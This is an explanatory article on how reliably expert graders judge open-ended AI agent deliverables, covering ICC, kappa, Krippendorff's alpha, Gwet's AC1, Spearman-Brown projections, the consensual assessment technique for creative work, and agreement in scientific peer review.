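# How reliably can experts grade the open-ended work of AI agents?

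## What does it mean for expert grades to be reliable?

AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers, spreadsheets and design programs. Each task ends in a deliverable, a finished piece of work such as a report, financial model, legal memo or short film. This work has no answer key, so benchmarks such as GDPval (tasks from professional occupations) and the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) depend on graders, people with experience in the field who judge each deliverable. Any inconsistency in their judgements affects the scores. Reliability is how consistent those judgements are, and psychologists, physicians and examiners developed most of the ways to measure it long before anyone graded an AI agent.

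Suppose an agent writes a report on the Polish heat pump market for a manufacturer that may open a sales office there, and three professionals grade it from 1 to 10. A strategy consultant gives it 8 because the recommendation is clear and the argument for it is easy to follow. A market analyst gives it 6 because it estimates market size from sales figures that predate a change in subsidies. A former sales director gives it 5 because it leaves out what installers charge, which the manufacturer would need to know before renting an office. All three have read the report correctly, but they disagree about how much each merit and fault should count.

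An answer key would have to settle that question in advance for every report an agent might write. Two excellent reports on this market could differ in almost every paragraph, and one might advise entry while the other advised waiting a year. Graders can check some parts, such as whether a sales figure matches its source, but a report with every figure right can still be useless to the manufacturer. A reference deliverable (a human professional's work on the same task) cannot serve as the answer key either, because it is one of many good answers, and an agent's report can differ from it and be better.

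The manufacturer has grades of 8, 6 and 5, and wants to know how much they depend on the report and how much on who happened to read it.

### Kinds of disagreement

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, describe reliability as the extent to which one can replicate a measurement, and express it as a ratio:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

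Reliability is the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences between the deliverables. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Reliability is 0 if all the differences between grades are noise and 1 if none are. In Koo and Li's invented example, six patients' true ranges of spinal movement have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors have a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6/(9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43.

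*Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, starts from the theory behind the ratio, in which a "true" score is the score one would expect over endless independent repetitions. For the heat-pump report, that means the average grade from every qualified person who might have read it. Nobody ever observes this average, and it may not be the right grade. If people in the trade overrate handsome charts, a large panel (the set of graders whose separate grades one combines) will very reliably give a grade that is too high. Whether grades measure the quality they are meant to measure is a separate question, called validity. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) had students rate photographs for trustworthiness, among other traits, and they point out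 that agreement between the students does not show how trustworthy the people in the photographs are. Low reliability does limit validity, because a grade that mostly reflects who did the grading cannot track quality closely.

Graders can also agree on the order of deliverables without agreeing on the grades. Suppose two graders mark four agents' reports on the same market. The first gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the second gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. (Figures for invented grades, here and below, were calculated for this reference.) The grades are perfectly consistent, with the same order and the same gaps, but the second grader's are always two points higher. The graders differ in severity, which is a grader's steady tendency to mark lower or higher than others. In Koo and Li's notation, consistency requires only that y = x + c, where x and y are two graders' grades and c is a constant, while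 absolute agreement requires y = x. The two-point difference doesn't affect which agent ranks best. But if a report needs a grade of 7 or higher to be fit for a client, one report qualifies under the first grader and three qualify under the second.

A grader may also give the same work a different grade a month later. Guggenmoos-Holzmann describes a clinician who read the same 100 ultrasound scans twice and reached a different finding on 12 of them. This inconsistency limits agreement between graders, since people can hardly agree with one another more closely than they agree with themselves. Kramer and colleagues had ten students per trait rate 200 faces, then rate them all again. For ratings of how masculine an unfamiliar face looked, the correlation between a student's two rounds averaged 0.87, and the correlation between different students averaged 0.79, so students agreed with one another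 almost as closely as with themselves. For dominance, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. Students were less consistent in rating dominance, but most of the gap between those two figures comes from stable differences of taste. An evaluation in which each grader sees each deliverable only once cannot separate a grader's own inconsistency from stable differences between graders.

### The statistics, and which grades they suit

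Raw agreement is the share of deliverables to which two graders give the same grade. It is easy to understand but can badly mislead. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes an Observer A who often answers "No". Observer B gives the same answer as A in 80% of cases, but so does Observer C, who answers "No" every time. Observer D's answers are unrelated to A's, yet they still match in 68% of cases.

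Cohen's kappa removes the matches that graders with these habits would reach by luck:

kappa = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pa is raw agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If one grader passes a share p of the deliverables and the other a share q, then Pe = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), the probability that both pass or both fail a deliverable if their verdicts are independent. With more than two categories, Pe is the sum of such products over all the categories. The clinician with the ultrasound scans found something in 18 of them at the first reading and in 20 at the second, so Pe is 0.69, and a raw agreement of 0.88 becomes a kappa of 0.61. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that chance agreement is calculated from an assumed model of how the grades would fall if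 there were no real agreement, rather than observed.

Plain kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a full disagreement, the same as a 1 against a 5. For ordered grades that throws information away, and weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026) sets out, the credit is

credit = 1 − (difference between the two grades / largest possible difference)²

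On a five-point scale, a one-step difference therefore gets 0.94 of full credit, a two-step difference gets 0.75, and a 1 against a 5 gets none. The same formula then applies, with Pa and Pe computed from these credits. The effect can be large. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored AI models for satellite and map data on how easy they were to obtain and run. All their disagreements were between levels 2 and 3, and weighted kappa was 0.91, higher than the unweighted figure. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that weighted kappa needs between 20 and 100 cases, depending on how many steps the scale has.

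Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For grades in points, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two grades of the same deliverable. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two grades in the data set, whichever deliverables they belong to. For pass/fail grades, a difference counts as 1 and a match as 0. Because the formula uses pairs of grades, it works with any number of graders, even if each has graded only some of the deliverables.

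For grades in points the standard choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the reliability ratio itself. Following ten Hove and colleagues, one splits the variance of the grades into a part Q for differences between deliverables, a part S for differences in the graders' severity, and a remainder D, which holds both a grader's particular liking for one deliverable and plain wavering. Then:

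single-grader ICC for agreement = Q / (Q + S + D)

single-grader ICC for consistency = Q / (Q + D)

Either formula gives the reliability of the average grade from a panel of k graders if S and D are each divided by k. Koo and Li count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to state which one they used, because "ICC = 0.80" alone could describe one grader or a panel, and could include or exclude severity.

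These formulas assume that every grader has seen every deliverable, which is seldom practical with long reports. If each deliverable has its own separate set of graders, S and D can't be estimated separately, and a low grade may mean weak work or a strict grader. Between these two designs are those in which the graders vary from one deliverable to the next but overlap. Ten Hove and colleagues wrote their guidelines largely for this case, because researchers had been analysing such data with formulas meant for one of the other two designs. They also argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat the graders in a reliability study as the only graders of interest, since the purpose is nearly always to generalise to others.

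Cronbach's alpha, which has nothing to do with Krippendorff's, comes from psychological testing, where it describes how well the items of a test hang together. Researchers apply it to panels by treating each grader as a test item:

Cronbach's alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the graders' separate variances / variance of their summed grades)

Kramer and colleagues note that the result equals the consistency ICC of the panel's average. It therefore ignores differences in how severely graders score and increases with the number of graders.

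The scores from the two graders above show how much the choice matters. One gave the four reports 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the other gave them 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Statistic | Grades it suits | Value for the two graders |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any, as a companion to another statistic | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Pass/fail, or a choice between two deliverables; two graders | −0.14 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | Ordered steps; two graders | 0.38 |
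| Krippendorff's alpha | Any kind, several graders, gaps allowed | 0.22 |
| Single-grader ICC, agreement | Points, where the grade itself matters | 0.45 |
| Single-grader ICC, consistency | Points, where only the ranking matters | 1.00 |
| Cronbach's alpha | Points averaged over a panel, ranking only | 1.00 |

Every value in the right-hand column is calculated correctly from the same eight grades. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that a single data set can be rated anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on the coefficient, so researchers who want to defend a grading procedure could search for the coefficient that makes it look best. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the coefficient that fits the claim they intend to make before they see the grades.

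### When passes are rare

When tasks are so difficult that most deliverables fail, kappa can be low even if graders rarely disagree. Suppose two graders each pass 4 of 100 deliverables, but only one of those passes is the same. They both fail 93 and disagree on six, so raw agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.923)/(1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. If each grader instead passed 50 and they still disagreed on six, raw agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.88.

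Such cases occur regularly in practice. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for another, but the published kappa is 0.00 for both. The second zero is a convention, because the formula yields zero divided by zero when both raters give every item the same grade. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated the form of summaries produced by software that extracts the reasoning from court decisions. They gave identical ratings 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but weighted kappa was −0.11.

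Statisticians have argued over this "kappa paradox" since Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards it as a fault in the coefficient. In his example, two raters sort 125 people by whether they show a trait. They agree that 118 people do, disagree about seven, and never agree that someone does not. Raw agreement is 94%, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly negative. Gwet argues that both formulas misjudge how much agreement occurs by chance. In his model, a rater is certain about most cases and flips a coin only over the doubtful ones. Agreement by chance then requires at least one coin flip, and half of the cases with a coin flip end in agreement. He estimates the share of cases with a coin flip as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of passes, so chance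 agreement is 2p(1 − p). Putting this into the usual formula gives his coefficient, AC1. For the two graders with four passes each, chance agreement drops from 0.923 to 0.077, and AC1 is 0.94.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared a set of coefficients over a million two-by-two tables, ranked AC1 among the best, and found Cohen's kappa to be a poor estimator. However, it used an older coefficient, G, as the benchmark, which for pass/fail grades equals twice the raw agreement minus one. Using G as the standard assumes that the rarity of passes should make no difference. AC1 also has a more practical advantage. In simulations reported in *Multi-Label Agreement*, it often varies less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when samples are small and grades are lopsided.

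Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, reply that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent graders with the same pass rate will *disagree*. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given raw agreement, it rises as passes become rarer, which is when graders are most likely to agree by chance. In the rare-pass example, two graders who each pass 4% of deliverables at random would score an AC1 of about 0.92 and a kappa of 0. Two who each pass four deliverables but never the same one would score an AC1 of 0.91 and a kappa of −0.04, while the pair who agree on one pass score 0.94 and 0.22. Vach and Gerke also object to interpreting AC1 with kappa's verbal scale, which runs from "slight" to "almost perfect", because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa.

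For agents that seldom succeed, Vach and Gerke have the stronger argument. Readers of the benchmark care about the passes, and of the seven deliverables that at least one grader passed, both graders passed only one. A kappa of 0.22 is a fair description of that, but a single deliverable can change it substantially. If the graders had agreed on two passes instead of one, kappa would have been 0.48. And where nearly every item gets the same grade, as with the court summaries, a kappa near zero mostly means that the sample had too little variety to show whether the annotators could tell good from bad. Publishing the four counts (both pass, both fail, and the passes given by only one grader, counted separately for each) takes one line and lets readers see all of this.

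### From one grader to a panel

Where an evaluation averages several graders, the average is what has to be dependable. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for it in 1910. If r is the reliability of one grader and k the number of graders, then

panel reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.40 and five graders, the formula gives 2.0/2.6, or 0.77. The formula is another form of the ICC. A single-grader reliability of 0.40 means that, of every 10 units of variance in the grades, 4 come from differences between the deliverables and 6 are error. Averaging five independent graders does not change the 4 but cuts the 6 to 1.2, so the reliability is 4/5.2, or 0.77. Each additional grader adds less, and doubling the number to ten would raise the reliability only to 0.87.

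In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters judged chatbots' answers to questions about recovery from spinal surgery. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.52 for a single rater and 0.77 for the average of three. The corresponding figures were 0.25 and 0.50 for accuracy, and 0.15 and 0.35 for relevance. Both figures in each pair come from the same split of the variance, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives the larger from the smaller. The larger figure is a projection about other panels of three like this one, and nobody recruited a second panel to test it.

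The projection assumes that the added graders are as good as the first ones and that graders' errors are independent. Graders share some errors if they discuss a case before grading it, or if they all learned the same fashion in slide design. Averaging does not reduce shared errors, and the formula counts them as quality.

A panel can also be highly reliable when its members hardly agree with one another. Kramer and colleagues asked students how much each face resembled the student's own mother or father, a question with no shared answer. For unfamiliar faces, the average correlation between students was 0.08, yet Cronbach's alpha for ten of them was 0.48. At a correlation of 0.10, eighty raters would reach an alpha of 0.90, the same as two graders who each had a reliability of 0.82. A published panel reliability therefore means little without the panel's size, which readers need to calculate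 the reliability of a single grader.

### The spread of quality

The reliability ratio, r, depends on how much the deliverables vary in quality as well as on the graders' errors. The same graders, making errors of the same size, will therefore look more reliable on a batch of work that varies widely in quality than on a uniform one.

Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had four experienced instructors grade handwritten answers to a physics exam problem. The instructors had written the rubric together and practised on other scripts. In the first round, each of them graded the same ten scripts on six skills, giving 0 to 3 points per skill. The ICC was 0.88, which Koo and Li would call good. It was 0.92 for the seven scripts that were clearly strong or clearly weak, but only 0.28 for the three in the middle. Tang and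 colleagues conclude that answers showing partial understanding are hard to grade consistently.

The published grades suggest instead that the ICC is low for the middle scripts mainly because they are close in quality. A recalculation made for this reference reproduces both the 0.88 for all ten scripts and the 0.28 for the middle three, taking those three to be the scripts with average grades of 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25. (It also shows that these values are for a single grader, although the paper describes its ICCs as the reliability of an average. For the panel of four they would be 0.97 and 0.61.) Across all ten scripts, the variance due to quality is about 23 and the error variance about 3.3. Across the middle three, quality variance falls to 1.7, while error variance rises only to 4.3, which raises one instructor's typical error from 1.8 to 2.1 points. If error variance had not risen at all,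 the ICC for the middle scripts would still have fallen to 0.34. The four instructors disagreed most over a weak script, which they graded 7, 5, 6 and 1.

Most of the error on the middle scripts came from differences in how strictly the instructors graded. On those scripts, the strictest instructor averaged four points below the most lenient, and the ICC rises from 0.28 to 0.54 when it measures only consistency, which ignores such differences.

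The 0.28 comes from only three scripts, and its 95% confidence interval, by the same recalculation, runs from roughly 0 to 0.95. The instructors could therefore agree almost perfectly on middling work or not at all. Selecting scripts with middling scores also lowers the figure, because it removes most of the spread. One of the published grades, a 20, exceeds the 18-point maximum, but it belongs to a strong script and doesn't affect the 0.28. In the second round, the instructors used a more detailed checklist and reached 0.94 overall and 0.89 on middling scripts. They also graded a different set of ten scripts, so the improvement may be due partly to the checklist and partly to the scripts.

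The rare-pass problem is the same effect with pass/fail grades. The variance of a pass/fail grade is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the deliverables pass and 0.04 when 4% do. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that one can read Cohen's kappa as an intraclass correlation as well as a correction for chance, so kappa has to fall as the variance does. Helena Kraemer and colleagues made a similar point in 2002, that high reliability is very hard to achieve, by any measure, in a population whose members are nearly alike. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts their point with Gwet's view.

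A reliability figure for AI agents' work therefore applies to the particular set of deliverables graded. A batch that mixes corrupted files and half-finished drafts with polished reports will yield a high ICC almost regardless of who grades it. If the same people grade the work of two leading agents of similar skill, the ICC will drop even if they are just as careful. Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied samples and three raters in a reliability study. The samples should vary about as much as the work to be compared. Otherwise, the study should also report the graders' typical error in points, which in the physics exams barely changed between the full set and the middle three.

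## How consistently do experts judge creative work?

Psychologists who study creativity also have to grade work that has no answer key. Their most popular method is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982. People who know the field grade a set of poems, collages or designs by their own standards, without conferring, and the researchers calculate how closely these experts agree. Such studies are a good test of how consistent experts' taste is when nobody tells them what to look for.

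Amabile wanted to learn how people's surroundings affect their creativity, for instance whether the promise of a prize makes their work better or worse. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) explain in *Consensual Assessment* that existing creativity tests were unsuitable because most resembled personality or IQ tests, which psychologists design to bring out lasting differences between people. Amabile needed to keep those differences small so that the effect of the prize would stand out.

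Amabile's conceptual definition describes a product as creative to the extent that it is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. This doesn't help someone grade collages, because it leaves open what counts as novel or appropriate. For measurement, she therefore used an operational definition, under which a product is creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is.

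### The procedure

A researcher who follows the rules that Hennessey and colleagues give would take these steps:

1. Set an open-ended task that needs little special skill, such as making a collage or writing a five-line poem.
2. Recruit graders with roughly equal experience of the field. They need not have produced outstanding work themselves. Many people qualify for collages, but far fewer do for physics or computer programming.
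3. Give the graders no criteria and no training, and don't let them confer.
4. Ask them to grade the works relative to one another. Against the best work ever made in the field, nearly everything an ordinary participant produces would end up at the bottom of the scale.
5. Show each grader the works in a different random order. If everyone saw the same order, they might agree only because they all tired at the same point in the pile.
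6. If nobody has used the task before, have the graders also grade technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal. Otherwise they might call a collage creative because it is neat or because they like it.

The researcher then calculates the reliability of the whole panel, now usually with Cronbach's alpha, and treats 0.70 as acceptable. If the panel reaches that level, the researcher sums or averages its grades to score each work. These scores are relative to the other works in the set. The best of thirty weak poems gets the highest score, so the technique can rank the poems but can't determine whether any of them is good enough to publish.

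### Why the graders get no criteria

Before Amabile, most researchers who asked people to grade creative products either gave the graders a definition of creativity or trained them to agree. Hennessey and colleagues object that this makes the agreement hard to interpret. If a researcher tells ten artists that unusual colour combinations are creative, the artists will probably agree about which collages are creative, but only because they all followed the same instruction. Without such an instruction, any agreement has to come from standards they already share.

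Amabile also had a practical reason for not giving judges criteria. She doubted that anyone could write objective ones for creativity, as Jeffries (2012) recounts in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, and her definition made them unnecessary. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, add that people expect creative work to include the unexpected, which is hard to specify in advance. They compare the technique to a prize committee, whose members rely on what they know of the field. In their view, poets who grade by a psychologist's guidelines are no longer using their own expertise.

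The drawback of a panel's grades is that they don't include the judges' reasons. If two poets both gave a poem 5 out of 6, one for its imagery and the other for its rhythm, the researcher would record perfect agreement.

### Panels of poets, teachers and designers

Amabile developed the technique over five years, in studies that by Jeffries's count involved 423 students and 125 graders. In one study, separate panels of artists, art teachers and psychologists graded paper collages made by 22 girls. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) reports that inter-rater reliability passed 0.70 in all three panels, ranging from 0.73 for the psychologists to 0.88 for the art teachers.

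Later experiments used poems. *Social Influences on Creativity* (Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield, 1984) asked 48 students to write five-line poems that began and ended with the word "Joy". Ten poets from a university English department, three of them undergraduates, graded the poems with a panel reliability of 0.87. *Motivation and Creativity* (Amabile, 1985) collected a poem about snow and a poem about laughter from each of 72 young writers. Twelve poets graded all 144 poems on a 40-point scale, with panel reliabilities of 0.82 for snow and 0.78 for laughter.

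Between writing the two poems, some of the writers ranked a list of reasons for writing that concerned money, recognition and careers. Their poems about laughter averaged 15.7 points, against 18.8 for writers who had seen no such list. The panel was consistent enough to reveal a difference between groups of about two dozen poems each, which was what Amabile needed, but telling two individual poems apart requires more consistency.

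These tasks were deliberately narrow, and it was unclear whether experts would still agree about work produced under varied conditions. In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004) used 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems from the schoolwork folders of American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. Some classes had written for as many as 30 different assignments. The 13 graders were five writers or editors, four creative writing teachers and four psychologists who study creativity, all with experience of reading such work. They worked by post and sorted each set into low, medium and high piles, then into six levels.

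Alpha was 0.957 for the personal narratives, 0.940 for the stories and 0.868 for the poems. Baer and colleagues say these values are higher than in almost all earlier research. They think this is probably because the writing, which came from schools of every kind, varied unusually widely in creativity.

Experts agreed less about graphic design. *A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) describes two pilot studies in which panel reliability was only 0.56 for T-shirt designs by beginners and 0.69 for words that designers had turned into pictures through lettering. Jeffries suspected that the works in each set were too alike, and that the graders differed in how much weight they gave to technical finish.

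For the main study, he chose 60 student artworks, 30 made from lettering and 30 from pairs of images. He used the students' marks to select five works at each of six levels of creativity for each set. Sixteen professional graphic designers, with an average of 17 years' experience, graded both sets. For each set, half received standard instructions and the other half were also told to grade creativity alone and disregard technical execution. With the added instruction, alpha was 0.82 rather than 0.73 for lettering and 0.80 rather than 0.75 for images.

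Jeffries recommends the extra instruction, and it is easy to include, but the evidence for it is weak. By Feldt's test, which compares two alphas from the same set of works, neither gain is statistically significant (calculated for this reference).

### What one expert's grade is worth

All these figures describe panels. The Spearman-Brown formula also works in reverse, and if R is the reliability of a panel of k graders, then

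single-grader reliability = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

An alpha of 0.90 from 13 graders, for example, gives 0.90/(13 − 10.8), or 0.41. The table applies the formula to the studies above and to a panel of ten poets who graded about 200 poems by college students. Kaufman and Baer give an alpha of 0.83 for that panel. The right-hand column was calculated for this reference, on the assumption that the graders were equally good and made independent errors.

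| Works | Graders | Panel reliability | Single-grader reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems on "Joy" (Amabile and colleagues) | 10 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Poems on "Snow" (Amabile) | 12 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Poems on "Laughter" (Amabile) | 12 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| College students' poems (Kaufman and Baer) | 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Eighth-graders' poems (Baer and colleagues) | 13 | 0.868 | 0.34 |
| Eighth-graders' stories (Baer and colleagues) | 13 | 0.940 | 0.55 |
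| Eighth-graders' personal narratives (Baer and colleagues) | 13 | 0.957 | 0.63 |
| Lettering, standard instructions (Jeffries) | 8 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Lettering, disregarding technique (Jeffries) | 8 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Images, standard instructions (Jeffries) | 8 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Images, disregarding technique (Jeffries) | 8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The collage study is missing because the conversion requires the size of each panel. Amabile's early panels had between three and 21 members. If the 0.88 came from three art teachers, each had a reliability of 0.71, but if it came from 21, each had a reliability of 0.26.

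Most of the single-grader figures are low. The figure for the snow poems is 0.28, which means that nearly three-quarters of the variance in one poet's grades comes from the poet rather than from any quality that poets in general would recognise. If the grades follow a bell curve, two of these poets would put a random pair of poems in the same order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the personal narratives, the most consistent set, two graders would agree on the order about 72% of the time. Two separate panels of twelve poets would agree on the order of about 81% of pairs of snow poems.

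The usual threshold of 0.70 is therefore easy to reach with a large panel. Ten graders need a single-grader reliability of only 0.19.

In one of the studies, experts may have agreed more than the table suggests. Baer and colleagues also correlated the grades of three random pairs of graders for each kind of writing. The correlations averaged 0.76 for stories, 0.79 for personal narratives and 0.66 for poems, well above the table's 0.55, 0.63 and 0.34. These results are hard to reconcile with the study's alphas. If the 13 graders' grades for the poems had correlated at 0.66 on average, alpha would have been about 0.96 rather than 0.868. Three pairs for each kind of writing are a small sample of the 78 possible ones, but all nine correlations were higher than the alphas imply. The alphas are still the safer basis because they draw on every grader.

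The figures for poems are between 0.23 and 0.40 in all five sets, whether the writers were schoolchildren or published poets. The same 13 graders were much more consistent about the eighth-graders' stories and narratives than about their poems. Either experts agree less about poetry or the poems varied less in quality, and alpha cannot show which. The design figures are less ambiguous because Jeffries deliberately spread the works over six levels, which should have raised agreement, yet a single designer's reliability was still 0.36 at most.

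### Criticisms of the technique

Cseh and Jeffries reviewed how researchers apply the technique and found that practice varied widely. In one study, two graders judged 439 engineering designs, while in another, 134 members of the public judged two mobile phones. Rating scales had between three and ten points, and researchers often gave no reason for their choice. Some let graders practise and discuss beforehand, which Amabile's rules forbid. In one data set, each grader apparently gave more than 3,500 grades. Nobody seems to have tested how many works a person can compare at once, although the method depends on such comparisons.

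This variety is arguably also a strength. Experts have reached acceptable agreement with different scales, tasks and instructions, so the result doesn't depend on one laboratory's methods. Cseh and Jeffries want to keep some of the flexibility, but they argue that researchers can't compare results across studies unless they agree on which rules are essential and report the procedures they used.

They also warn that panels of more than about ten graders may produce a falsely high reliability. The figure is misleading only if one reads alpha as the agreement between individual graders. A bigger problem is Amabile's advice to use as many graders as it takes to reach acceptable agreement, because a researcher can almost always reach it by adding more graders.

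Published studies probably make experts look more consistent than they are, because researchers can't use scores from a panel whose agreement falls below the threshold. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Maud Hickey in which three composers graded children's musical compositions. The composers did not agree with one another, so Hickey could not use their grades, although panels of music teachers and theorists did agree about the same pieces.

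Experts who seem to agree about creativity may instead be agreeing about something easier to see, such as technical quality. Hennessey and colleagues write that grades for the creativity of collages have usually not correlated significantly with grades for technical quality. But Jeffries points to correlations as high as 0.77 in Amabile's 1982 studies and 0.71 in a later study by Hennessey. When the two grades correlate that strongly, agreement about creativity is hard to distinguish from agreement about technical quality alone.

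High agreement among experts also doesn't show that their grades are stable over time. Baer and colleagues mention fairly high stability over 11 months, but that finding concerns writers who produced a second story or poem after the interval, not graders who returned to the same work. In *Creativity Assessment over Time*, Philipp Barth and Georg Stadtmann point out that agreement between graders cannot capture error from grades shifting over time. This error matters most when an evaluation compares scores from different dates, as when one panel grades last year's agents and another grades this year's.

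### Shared taste or shared training

Experts in a field read the same things and often have the same teachers, so their agreement may reflect what they have learned to like. Amabile would accept this, since in her account experts absorb the standards of their field over years and the technique measures work against those standards. Hennessey and colleagues describe every judgement of creativity as bound to a time and place. Teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea agreed well with others in their own country about collages and stories by children. But each group graded only local work, so the result does not show whether a Korean and an American teacher would agree about the same collage.

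A better test is to compare experts with different training. Kaufman and Baer report how writers, teachers and psychologists graded 27 stories and 28 poems. The six published correlations between the groups' average grades ranged from 0.67 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.76. Even groups with identical taste would not correlate perfectly, because an average of only four or five graders is unreliable. If these were the same 13 people as in the 2004 study, two such groups would correlate at only about 0.70 (calculated for this reference). Profession therefore made no visible difference, at least among people who were all used to reading children's writing.

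On the collages, however, the artists' grades correlated at only 0.44 with the psychologists'. If the two panels had the same taste, we would expect a correlation of at least 0.71, given how reliable each panel was. The gap could still be due to chance, because there were only 22 collages and the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from 0.02 to 0.73.

Information other than the work itself, such as the artist's age, can also shift a whole panel's grades. Hennessey had undergraduates grade collages by children and adults. She told some graders the artists' true ages, gave others false ages, and told the rest nothing about age. Graders who were given ages, true or false, graded the collages as more creative than those who weren't. Reliability was high in all three groups, because information that affects every grader in the same way doesn't reduce their agreement.

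### Fiction written by AI

In 2023, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues adapted the technique to AI-written fiction in *Art or Artifice?*. Ten creative writers assessed 48 short stories, 12 from the *New Yorker* and 36 by language models of the time, with three writers reading each story. Contrary to Amabile's rule against criteria, the writers answered 14 yes/no questions about matters such as pacing, character and originality. Chakrabarty and colleagues based the questions on the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, an established psychological test. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.41 on single questions, and experts' total scores correlated at 0.69.

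That 0.69 is higher than any single-grader figure in the table, but the stories varied widely in quality. The professional stories passed three to ten times as many questions as the models' stories. Much of the agreement may have come from recognising that a *New Yorker* story was better than the output of a 2023 chatbot, so the figure does not show that experts find AI fiction easy to grade.

In a 2025 study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models worked from a prompt alone. They preferred the AI writing, though by a smaller margin on quality,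 after the researchers further trained a model on an author's complete works.

A narrow overall margin can mean that the experts disagreed about each pair of passages, or that they agreed about each pair but preferred the AI's passage in some and the human writer's in others. Both can produce the same overall preference, so a reader deciding whether to trust the result would need to know how much the experts agreed on each pair.

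Neither study measured agreement about AI stories alone, so neither shows that experts agree less about a story because an AI wrote it. The 2023 agreement figures pool human and AI stories, and every 2025 comparison was between a human story and an AI story. Experts will probably agree less when they grade stories by several leading models, because those stories are closer in quality, as the T-shirt designs may have been. If the variance in quality among the eighth-graders' stories had been half as large and the graders' errors had stayed the same, one grader's reliability would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.38, and the panel's from 0.94 to 0.89.

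## How consistently do professionals judge one another's work?

When poets grade poems, a single grader's reliability is between about 0.23 and 0.40. Professionals can check parts of work that has a practical purpose, such as a scientific paper, an insurance quote or a diagnosis, and they often share rules for judging it, which might help them agree. In some fields they do agree more than the poets, but scientists who review one another's papers are only about as consistent as the poets.

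### Scientific papers

Journals ask two or more researchers in the field to advise the editor on whether to publish each submitted paper. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of how much these reviewers agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17. Larger studies found less agreement, and the ICC drops to 0.23 under a method that gives them more weight. Bornmann and colleagues consider the studies that found high agreement less credible. However, their method makes agreement look too low in one respect. Nine of the 44 coefficients behind the 0.34 are plain correlations between reviewers, and they squared these even though such a correlation already estimates a single reviewer's reliability.

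The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice tested their reviewing by sending about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, each normally with at least three reviewers and a chair. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that in 2014 both committees accepted 22 of 166 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Raw agreement was 74% and kappa was 0.33. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. Kappa was 0.34, or 0.31 without the 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. (The kappas were calculated for this report.) In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

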